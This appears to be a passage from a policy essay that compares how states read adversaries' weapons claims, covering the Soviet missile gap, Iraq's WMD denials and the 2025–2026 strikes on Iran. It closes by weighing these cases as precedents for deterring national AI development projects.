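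At that point the Soviet Union had no ICBMs ready for combat. The first went on duty in January 1960, and only two were in place by the end of that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Bird and Bird report four launchers in mid-1960 and four a year later in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and declassified records. Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, remembered about six missiles in the National Park Service interview *Sergei Khrushchev*.

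When Sergei Khrushchev asked his father, Nikita, why he exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, Nikita replied that the number didn't matter much as long as "Americans believed in our power." The historian Timothy Naftali, a panelist at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, says Russian records show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and knew how weak they were. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumers, which made him even more dependent on missiles that would take years to build. He boasted because he was weak, so Americans who took his boasts as a sign of confidence would have misunderstood him.

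### The missile gap

Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind, and politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap." In an estimate completed in February 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have. Bird and Bird's collection compares these forecasts, and the higher ones from Air Force intelligence, with what the Soviets built.

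| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Khrushchev's words had some direct influence on these figures. In June 1959 CIA analysts wrote a paper that accepted his claim of mass production as fact. But they had also seen real missile tests, and Soviet secrecy kept them from learning much else.

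Some of what they did know contradicted him. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it learned of only 15 and concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated that deploying 500 missiles might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find signs of them. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites without conclusively identifying any operational ICBMs outside the test range.

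Air Force intelligence concluded that the searchers had missed the missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan, another member of the JFK Library panel, described Air Force slide shows that included a photograph of a medieval tower in Siberia, which the generals said might have an ICBM inside. Nobody could prove that it didn't, and because the U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, the missiles could also have been somewhere else.

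The same thing had happened with bombers. At a 1955 air show, the Soviets repeatedly flew the same planes past Western military attachés, and American analysts later predicted a fleet of 500. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be building nearly that many. According to Kaplan, analysts who were sure that Moscow wanted to be able to strike first decided that it must have switched to missiles and kept the figure of 500.

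Many Americans had reasons to believe in the missile gap. The Air Force wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, and Senator John F. Kennedy used the issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. After Sputnik, Gallup had found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik*. President Eisenhower doubted the gap but could not explain why without revealing the U-2 flights.

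### How satellites ended the bluff

In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, although the Air Force still believed there were about 50. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which records the new estimate, also lists 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within range of Europe. Khrushchev therefore had real weapons to back his threats against America's European allies.

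On October 21, 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric publicly rejected the Kremlin's exaggerated weapons claims. He said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts at face value, according to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed*. In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. He also announced faster deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and more production capacity for the Minuteman ICBM.

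Gilpatric later told WGBH that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had known since February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favor. The country still built 1,000 ICBMs. In Naftali's account, President Kennedy asked McNamara why it needed so many, and the answer was that nobody wanted to take the political blame if the Soviets started a big program and pulled ahead four years later. Khrushchev's boasts helped supporters of the build-up and left the Soviet Union further behind, but they were not the build-up's only cause, since the Air Force would have asked for more missiles whatever he said.

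Naftali thinks Gilpatric's speech also made Khrushchev more dangerous. With his bluff exposed, Khrushchev tried to frighten the Americans by putting pressure on them around the world, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Sergei Khrushchev said his father sent missiles to Cuba to prevent an American invasion. He could have had both motives. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration suggested privately telling Khrushchev that they knew he was bluffing, since the Kennedy brothers had a back channel to him.

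The United States responded to the Soviet boasts with spending and reconnaissance. If it had instead treated a claim to mass-produce ICBMs as the trigger for an attack, it would have had to start a war in February 1959 over missiles that did not exist, and the Soviet Union could have retaliated with its bombers.

### Iraq's denials

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place until inspectors could confirm that it had. Iraq hid some of this material and then secretly destroyed most of it that year. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and former weapons chief, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted it had concealed missiles, but insisted it had destroyed them by late 1991. The UN could not verify this, and the admission made inspectors trust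 Iraq less. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

A CIA review completed in January 2006 concluded that by the end of 1995 Iraq's statements were "for the most part, accurate." In a passage quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), the reviewers wrote that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether the statements might be accurate, because Iraq had long deceived inspectors and its outward behavior had hardly changed.

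Saddam's record made suspicion reasonable. He had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds, and he had invaded two neighbors. His government had openly praised the attacks of September 11, 2001, as President Bush reminded the UN General Assembly a year later. This record was evidence of what Saddam might want, but it gave officials no information about what weapons he had in 2002.

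The Bush administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 lowered the standard of proof for using force. It argued for anticipatory action against grave threats "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an enemy's attack. It also proposed adapting the idea of an imminent threat to the "capabilities and objectives" of adversaries, so that a hostile government's aims would count as well as any visible preparation to attack.

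In a National Intelligence Estimate the following month, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They put its chemical stockpile at between 100 and 500 metric tons, and said they were seeing only part of its weapons efforts because Iraq hid them so well. Most agencies thought that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but Energy Department experts thought they were probably for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the case for a revived nuclear program compelling.

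The estimate was less alarming about Saddam's plans, judging that for the time being he was stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States because he feared giving Washington a stronger reason for war. The British government published its own dossier in September 2002. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

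That November the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to comply, and inspectors returned. On December 7 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no banned weapons. Much of it repeated older documents, and it did not account for chemical and biological material that inspectors had listed as missing. The American government treated these gaps as lies. The gaps were a failure to comply, but Iraq could not produce records of everything it had destroyed, and it could not truthfully declare weapons it did not have.

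On January 15, 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the inspectors' failure to find new evidence "could be evidence, in and of itself, of Iraq's noncooperation." Three weeks later, Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation as proof of concealment. In it, one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study of Iraqi records found that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the conversation. The Iraqis had been trying to remove traces of old programs to pass inspection.

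Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council on February 14, 2003, that his teams had found no banned weapons in Iraq apart from a few empty chemical munitions. He warned against assuming that the unaccounted-for material existed, though he did not rule it out. The invasion began on March 20.

### What the investigators found

The American government sent the Iraq Survey Group to hunt for the weapons. In the fall of 2004, the group, then led by former UN inspector Charles Duelfer, reported that it had found no stockpiles. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* states that Iraq's capability to make weapons of mass destruction had been "essentially destroyed in 1991." The Iraq Inquiry notes that Duelfer left open a small possibility that some weapons remained.

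The investigators concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions, keep Iraq's scientific expertise and rebuild his arsenal afterward, probably with an emphasis on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. He believed that such weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and kept American troops from marching on Baghdad in 1991. But the investigators found no written plan for rearmament and no group of officials assigned to it. Saddam's lieutenants understood his goal from long association with him and from "infrequent, but firm" spoken remarks.

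That evidence is limited because Duelfer's team relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution, some of whom blamed colleagues who had died or fled. The investigators checked what they could against documents, but they had difficulty checking intentions that no one had written down.

A presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor intelligence gathering and analysts' attachment to their assumptions. Analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. The commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it had no authority to examine how politicians used those conclusions.

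The British inquiry led by Sir John Chilcot concluded in July 2016 that Blair's government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified" and had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful ways to disarm Iraq. The intelligence agencies made the original error, but British ministers removed much of the doubt that remained in the agencies' reports.

### Why would an unarmed state stay ambiguous?

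If Saddam had no weapons, he seemingly had every reason to prove it. The most common explanation for his evasiveness is that he wanted to keep Iran guessing. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer told the Senate that this was the main aim of a deliberate strategy of ambiguity. He also said that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons. Saddam told his FBI interrogator something similar in 2004, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. He said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out.

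In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) use game theory to show why this could be rational. In their model, a small power decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. The big power doesn't know whether the small one has weapons or whether it is the reckless kind that might share them with terrorists. The small power doesn't know how much the big one wants a war.

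Baliga and Sjöström distinguish three kinds of big power. Doves would never attack, hawks would attack in any case, and opportunists would attack an unarmed state but not a normal armed one. A small power that proves it is unarmed risks attack by an opportunist, so if it had to reveal everything, it would always try to arm. If it can refuse inspections, doubt about whether it is armed gives it some protection, and it may not bother to build the weapons. They conclude that ambiguity can leave even the big power better off, because it faces fewer armed opponents.

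An unarmed state can hide its weakness by refusing inspectors only if armed states sometimes refuse them too. Otherwise, refusal would show that a state is unarmed. In the model, an armed state has a reason to refuse, because revealing its weapons might convince the big power that it is reckless.

The big power's choice comes down to a short formula. Let a be what it gains by attacking an unarmed state, q the chance that the state is armed, c the harm the weapons would do to the attacker in a war, and d the harm it expects from leaving them in the other state's hands. Attacking is worth a − q × c and holding back is worth −q × d, so it attacks if

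a > q × (c − d).

The figures below are invented, but they show how differently the same suspicion can affect different attackers.

| Type of big power | a | c | d | Attacks if the chance of weapons is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | −5 | 60 | 10 | Never attacks |
| Opportunist | 10 | 60 | 10 | Below 20% |
| Hawk | 60 | 60 | 10 | Anything from 0 to 100% |
| "Tough dove" | −5 | 60 | 80 | Above 25% |

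Baliga and Sjöström discuss an extension of their model that includes a "tough dove", which has no wish to attack an unarmed state but will attack an armed one because it thinks leaving the weapons in place would be worse than facing them in a war. Ambiguity about whether a state is armed therefore provokes the tough dove, even though it deters an opportunist.

Saddam faced more than one possible attacker. If Iran was the opportunist and the United States, after September 11, was the tough dove, then to be safe from both he needed each to put the chance that he had weapons between 20 and 25 percent, which no government could arrange. If both put it at 50 percent, he would deter Iran but provoke an American invasion. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this kind of problem, with one enemy tempted to attack by weakness and another by signs of arming.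 In that model, whether ambiguity works depends on how hawkish the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

If Washington was determined to overthrow Saddam Hussein, opening every warehouse to inspectors would not have saved him. The United States had made his removal its official policy in 1998. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) cites an Iraqi officer who said that after 1995 Iraq blocked inspectors only when it considered their actions a direct threat to Saddam. The article adds that the CIA was trying to organize a coup at the time. A dictator may keep inspectors out of his palaces because he fears assassination, and analysts may then conclude that he keeps weapons there.

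In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the big power can also send a message before the small one decides whether to arm. A tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, makes the small power more likely to seek weapons. A conciliatory message can persuade it to hold back, but only if it doesn't suspect that a hawkish power is pretending to be dovish. A state with a reputation for wanting regime change would therefore struggle to reassure others.

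The model assumes that inspectors can certify that a state is unarmed, but Blix's teams could not certify the absence of weapons that Iraq had destroyed in secret 12 years earlier. Historians also disagree about whether Saddam was bluffing. Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraqi officials were trying, clumsily, to work out how much past cheating they could admit without being punished. That would explain why Iraq kept denying that it had weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a bluff meant to frighten Iran. But Baliga and Sjöström cite an account based on captured records in which Saddam told his inner circle that the weapons were gone and "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought it would embolden his enemies.

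### When finding nothing changes nothing

Bayes' rule can illustrate the mistake that American analysts made over Soviet missiles and again over Iraq. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a country has banned weapons, and inspectors search for several months and find nothing. If the inspectors had a 90 percent chance of finding any weapons that existed, the analyst's estimate should fall to 47 percent. If they had a 50 percent chance, it should fall to 82 percent. But if the analyst believes the country hides weapons so well that the inspectors had only a 5 percent chance, the estimate stays at almost 90 percent.

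A strong belief in a rival's hostile intent can raise both figures in this calculation, because it makes the rival seem more likely to have weapons and more likely to hide them well. An empty warehouse is then very weak evidence that the weapons don't exist. This reasoning can be reasonable, since some countries do hide weapons well. In 1991, for example, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear program was much further along than American intelligence had realized.

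Rumsfeld's remark went further by treating the unsuccessful search as though it were itself obstruction. Obstructing a search can be a reason for more suspicion. An unsuccessful search can leave a high estimate of the chance that a country has weapons almost unchanged, but it can never raise it, since inspectors would also find nothing in a country without weapons.

Evidence eventually settled the missile question because ICBMs of that period needed large launch sites, and satellites could photograph the possible locations without Khrushchev's permission. The Air Force still defended a high estimate after most of the evidence was in. Iraq's supposed weapons stocks could have fit in a few buildings, and satellites could not rule out that some building in the country held them.

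State B would run into this problem if it treated the rally speech as proof that A has a secret project to monopolize AI. B would expect A to deny it, and if A opened one data center to visitors, B would wonder about the others. Once B has decided what A intends, hardly anything A could say or show would count in A's favor. B can guard against this by writing down in advance what it would expect to see if A had no such project, and how long it would have to look before changing its mind.

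### What the Iraq war cost, and the case for it

Time counts 4,486 American and 318 allied troops killed in the Iraq War. Chilcot put Iraqi deaths by July 2009 at 150,000 or more, most of them civilians, and said more than a million people had been driven from their homes. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2014 that Congress had approved about $815 billion for the war.

The war also made later warnings harder to believe. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to support military action against Syria, which, unlike Iraq in 2003, had chemical weapons and had used them near Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron admitted in the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote by 285 to 272.

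Bush defended the invasion after Duelfer's report came out, saying on October 7, 2004, that it proved Saddam had "retained the knowledge, the materials, the means and the intent" to produce banned weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. He had also argued that after September 11 this was "a risk we could not afford to take" (PBS, 2004). The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* described Saddam as a sort of "WMD-in-waiting" and quoted an official who said that to understand Iraq, one had to understand Saddam.

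The defenders have a stronger argument in the weakening of sanctions. Duelfer's team found that Iraq had made about $11 billion in illicit income since the early 1990s, and that by the end of 1999 it was close to escaping the embargo in practice. Iraqi engineers had drawn up plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometers, well over the UN limit of 150, though none had reached production. If the sanctions had collapsed and the inspectors had stayed away, Saddam would probably have tried to rearm.

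But Bush's list mixes an intention that Duelfer found good evidence for with means that Iraq mostly lacked. Saddam was waiting for sanctions to end, and the Survey Group thought he avoided starting a weapons program because its discovery would have kept them in place. That made his intention a good reason to repair the sanctions and keep the inspectors in Iraq. The inspectors had been back for less than four months when the invasion began, and they had found no stockpiles because Iraq had none.

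## What part did Iranian statements play in the 2025 strikes?

Iraq had no banned weapons left in 2003, but Iran did have enriched uranium in 2025, and IAEA inspectors had measured it. On June 13, 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders. On June 22 the United States bombed three of the nuclear sites. The war killed more than a thousand people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. For decades Iran's leaders had called for Israel's disappearance while denying that they wanted nuclear weapons. In 2024 some began hinting that they might build them.

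### Threats, denials and hints

The best-known hostile statement came from President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, at a conference in Tehran on October 26, 2005. News agencies reported that he said Israel must be "wiped off the map." He was quoting Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, and the Persian sentence has no word for "map." The historian Juan Cole translated it as a statement that the regime occupying Jerusalem must "vanish from the page of time." On that reading, Ahmadinejad was predicting the end of a government, which fits his mention of the fall of the Shah and the Soviet Union in the same speech. But the Iranian government's own translators also used "wiped."

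Neither translation of the sentence refers to a weapon, and the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, controlled nuclear policy, not Ahmadinejad. Khamenei called Israel a "cancerous tumor," and in September 2015 he predicted that it would not exist in 25 years. Iran had agreed two months earlier to give up most of its enriched uranium, so his hostility was a poor guide to the nuclear program that year.

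Iran's denials were just as constant. Officials cited a fatwa, or religious ruling, in which Khamenei had forbidden nuclear weapons, and Iranian diplomats presented it to the IAEA in August 2005. Some versions forbid making and storing the weapons, while others mention only their use. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, argues that it was always a narrow ban on use that Tehran "falsely sold" as a ban on the bomb. He works for an opposition group and wants the government destroyed, but the versions do differ.

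Iran's denials that it was seeking a nuclear weapon were weak evidence, because a state with a secret weapons program would deny it too. The denials were also false about the past, since the IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. American intelligence agencies believed that Khamenei had suspended the effort in 2003 and had not restarted it. If they were right, Iran's denials in 2025 were true.

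The hints began in earnest in April 2024, when Iran and Israel first attacked each other directly. Ahmad Haghtalab, the general in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites, said that Iran might review its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened them. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said in May that Iran would have to change its doctrine if its existence were at stake, and in November that only the fatwa kept it from building a bomb. In March 2025 another adviser, Ali Larijani, warned that an American attack would force Iran to seek a bomb.

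These hints were deterrent threats. Each described what Iran might do if someone attacked or endangered it, so an enemy who attacked because of them would meet the condition Iran had set. The hints could also provoke the attack they were meant to prevent, and by Trager's reasoning about dangerous messages, that risk made them more informative than slogans about Israel. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reported in 2024 that such talk added to his doubts about whether Iran had declared everything it should.

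### What the inspectors had measured

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power plants. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and in April 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 percent. It had 275 kilograms of this material in February 2025 and 409 kilograms in mid-May. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's estimate for June 13, the day the bombing started, as 440.9 kilograms. By the agency's rule of thumb, about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten bombs.

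By enriching uranium to 60 percent, Iran had done nearly all the work needed to reach the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, only about 7 are the useful kind, uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 percent, and only about 4 more to reach 90 percent, though the work isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into metal, build a device that would explode properly and, for most military purposes, fit it to a missile.

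Inspectors knew less about the rest of the program. In 2021 Iran stopped allowing short-notice visits and other extra checks, and in 2022 it removed many of the IAEA's cameras. The agency could still measure uranium at the declared plants, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made or where they all were.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The finding mostly concerned Iran's failure to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites, much of it linked to work done before 2004. Two weeks earlier, the agency had reported no credible signs of a current secret program of that kind.

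Iran responded to the vote by announcing another enrichment plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit.

### "I don't care what she said"

On March 25, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that American agencies still judged that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the old program. She added that Iran's stockpile was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that the taboo on discussing such weapons in public had weakened, which had probably emboldened officials who wanted them.

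Her agencies therefore treated the hints as evidence that the argument inside Iran was shifting, not that Iran had made a decision.

When a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony on June 17, he answered, "I don't care what she said," and insisted that Iran had been very close to having a weapon. Three days later he said that she was wrong. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to finish one. This was compatible with her testimony, which was mainly about what Iran had decided rather than what it could do. Trump had conflated the two. He may have seen later intelligence, but his government published none showing that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

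### How Israel and the United States justified the strikes

In his speech on June 13, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had openly called for Israel's destruction for decades, had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, and had in recent months taken unprecedented steps to turn that uranium into weapons. He restated the Begin doctrine, saying that Israel would not let those who called for its annihilation develop the means to achieve it. Trump also cited the slogans "Death to America" and "Death to Israel" when he announced the American strikes, but he said their objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

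| Argument | Israel | United States | Evidence available in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared hostility | Decades of calls for Israel's destruction | Decades of "Death to America" | Public and mostly undisputed |
| Enrichment | Enough uranium for nine bombs | The stated target | IAEA measurements |
| Secret weapons work | New steps in recent months | Not essential to the case | Israeli intelligence that American analysts doubted |

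The claim about secret work was the most alarming and had the least public evidence behind it. Israeli officials described research by scientists from the old program on detonators and other bomb components. According to The Wall Street Journal, American officials who saw the intelligence did not think it showed a decision to build a bomb. Such research shortens the path to a weapon, but a country might do it either because it wants a weapon or because it wants the option to build one. When an interviewer asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio on June 22 whether Khamenei had ordered a weapon, Rubio said the question was irrelevant because Iran already had everything it needed.

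Iran's declared hostility had hardly changed in 20 years, so it cannot explain why the attack came in 2025. Iran's stockpile and its ability to defend itself had changed. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, soon after Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and damaged Iran's air defenses. In terms of the decision rule, an attack would now do less harm to Israel and was more likely to work.

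Iran's hostility still mattered because it made a measured capability more frightening. Japan has more than eight tons of separated plutonium at home, enough for over a thousand bombs, and nobody proposes to bomb its plants. Japan's acceptance of full inspections explains part of the difference, but Israel would also have been less alarmed by 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a friendly state. However, in 2005, when Iran had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium, Ahmadinejad's speech drew condemnation but no air strikes.

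### How much damage did the strikes do?

American aircraft dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Trump announced that the plants were "completely and totally obliterated." Over the next ten days, officials gave widely different estimates of the damage.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
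| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked June 24 | A delay of a few months, with low confidence |
| CIA, June 25 | Several key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, June 25 | A delay of many years in Iran's ability to develop weapons |
| Grossi, late June | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| Pentagon, July 2 | A delay of one to two years, probably closer to two |

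Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Rebuilding an industrial plant with thousands of centrifuges could take years, while a small hidden workshop could enrich existing uranium from 60 to 90 percent much sooner. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. The damage to the buildings is well established, but nobody outside Iran can reliably estimate from it how many months Iran would need to build a bomb.

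### From one war to the next

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). Iran still let inspectors into some undamaged sites. In September Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted.

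The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that American and Iranian negotiators had met two days earlier, and that the 2025 attack had also interrupted talks. The United States claimed that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear program. Iran said it had not enriched any uranium since June 2025, but it was keeping inspectors out of the sites where they might have verified this.

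The February strikes killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran attacked American bases, Israel and Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A ceasefire followed in April, and on June 17 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Iran reaffirmed in the memorandum that it would never acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed that Iran's enriched uranium should at least be diluted inside the country under IAEA supervision, and that the United States would end all sanctions in return. They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the rest.

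The United States and Iran disagreed even about what they had discussed. After the first round of talks, Vice President JD Vance spoke of good progress on nuclear matters, while Iran's Foreign Ministry said that nobody had discussed details. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, announced that inspections would take place, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister wrote the same day that there was "no plan for access" to the damaged sites.

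Fighting resumed in July, and the 60 days ran out on August 17 without a deal. American intelligence analysts had concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* describes the disputes over the nuclear program, the strait and sanctions as still unresolved.

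On December 7 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said that the new supreme leader had not authorized nuclear talks. He also mocked Trump's threats against Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground complex, telling students, "So, go and hit that mountain. It is a mountain" (Naharnet, *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks*, 2026). Tehran denies that the complex is a nuclear site, but American and Israeli officials think Iran has moved centrifuges there.

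### More talk, fewer inspectors

The program is much less open than it was on June 12, 2025, and inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since. Grossi warned in Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) that by September 2026 they had had virtually no access to any Iranian nuclear facility for six months. In the following quarter they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Reuters reported in November that the IAEA doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The figure of 440.9 kilograms of uranium is almost 18 months old, and the agency cannot say how much of it survives or where it is.

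Iranians talk about the bomb far more freely. On October 30, 2026, a prominent Friday prayer leader in Tehran called revising the nuclear doctrine "a national demand," Isfahani reports. In November, General Mohammad Jafar Asadi said that religious rulings on building a bomb could change with circumstances. In remarks published in Vetogate's *مسؤول عسكري إيراني يلمح إلى إمكانية تغيُّر فتوى صناعة السلاح النووي* (2026), he added that this was a matter for clerics, who might reach different conclusions about the same act.

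Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi went further in an interview broadcast on December 7, after the United States and Israel had killed Khamenei. Iranian officials had named Khamenei's fatwa as the obstacle to a bomb, but Araghchi said it no longer existed now that Khamenei was dead, according to Akila News (2026). He also said that a deal with Washington could still ensure that Iran never built a weapon.

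Isfahani considers three explanations for the new rhetoric. It may be bluster, Iran may be dropping an old limit so that it can offer to restore it in negotiations, or the government may be preparing the public for a real change of policy. He thinks the last is most likely because the sermons, rallies and petitions seem coordinated. But coordination would fit a bargaining campaign just as well, and Araghchi's offer of a deal in the same interview fits bargaining better. Iran could be both bargaining and preparing the public if its leaders have not yet decided.

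Mojtaba Khamenei, who would decide whether Iran builds a nuclear weapon, is harder to read than his father was. He has not appeared in public since an Israeli strike wounded him in February, and he has never publicly called for a bomb. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that American intelligence agencies nevertheless believe he wants a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. The officials who described this assessment cautioned that much of the evidence dates from before the war. The agencies have again had to judge intentions without a declaration, and this time they have hardly any measurements to check their judgment against.

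The strikes have also made Iran's secrecy harder to interpret. Suppose an analyst sees a 30 percent chance that Iran is building a bomb, and thinks that 95 percent of states building one would refuse inspectors, compared with 20 percent of states that aren't. A refusal would then raise the estimate to 67 percent. But after two bombing campaigns, a state with no bomb project may also refuse, for fear that inspectors' reports will help an enemy choose targets. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran cites security, along with an American reward offer for nuclear information. If 80 percent of states without a bomb project would refuse after such attacks, a refusal would raise the estimate only to 34 percent.

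### Is AI deterrence like the campaign against Iran?

In September 2025, between the two wars, Hendrycks and Khoja described MAIM as "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts," in contrast to nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. By RAND's definitions, though, the 2025 strikes were preventive rather than preemptive unless an Iranian attack was imminent.

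The American case for the 2025 strikes rested mainly on an activity, enrichment. The comparison therefore supports the part of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that puts the red line at an activity, intelligence recursion. It does not support a red line against declarations, because Israel and the United States tolerated Iranian slogans for decades.

Iran is a less encouraging example of deterrence. American and Israeli leaders had threatened force for some 20 years, and Iran still enriched uranium to 60 percent. A defender of the threats can answer that they prevented what mattered most, because American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had not restarted the weapons work it suspended in 2003. But Israel and the United States attacked anyway, during negotiations. Schelling's point about assurances is that a threat restrains its target only if the target expects to be safe when it complies.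 If state A stopped just short of a recursion and state B still sabotaged its data centers, other states would learn that stopping short would not protect them.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to lead states toward inspections, calling it "an organic pathway toward cooperation." In Iran, the use of force has so far had the opposite effect. They could fairly reply that MAIM calls for agreed escalation steps and constant dialogue, which were missing here, and that Iran accepted strict inspections in 2015 after years of pressure. That pressure was largely sanctions and sabotage short of open war, which is closer to what they recommend than the bombing was. But the United States later left the deal that the inspections depended on, so a lasting version of MAIM would need the threatening side to keep its promises too.

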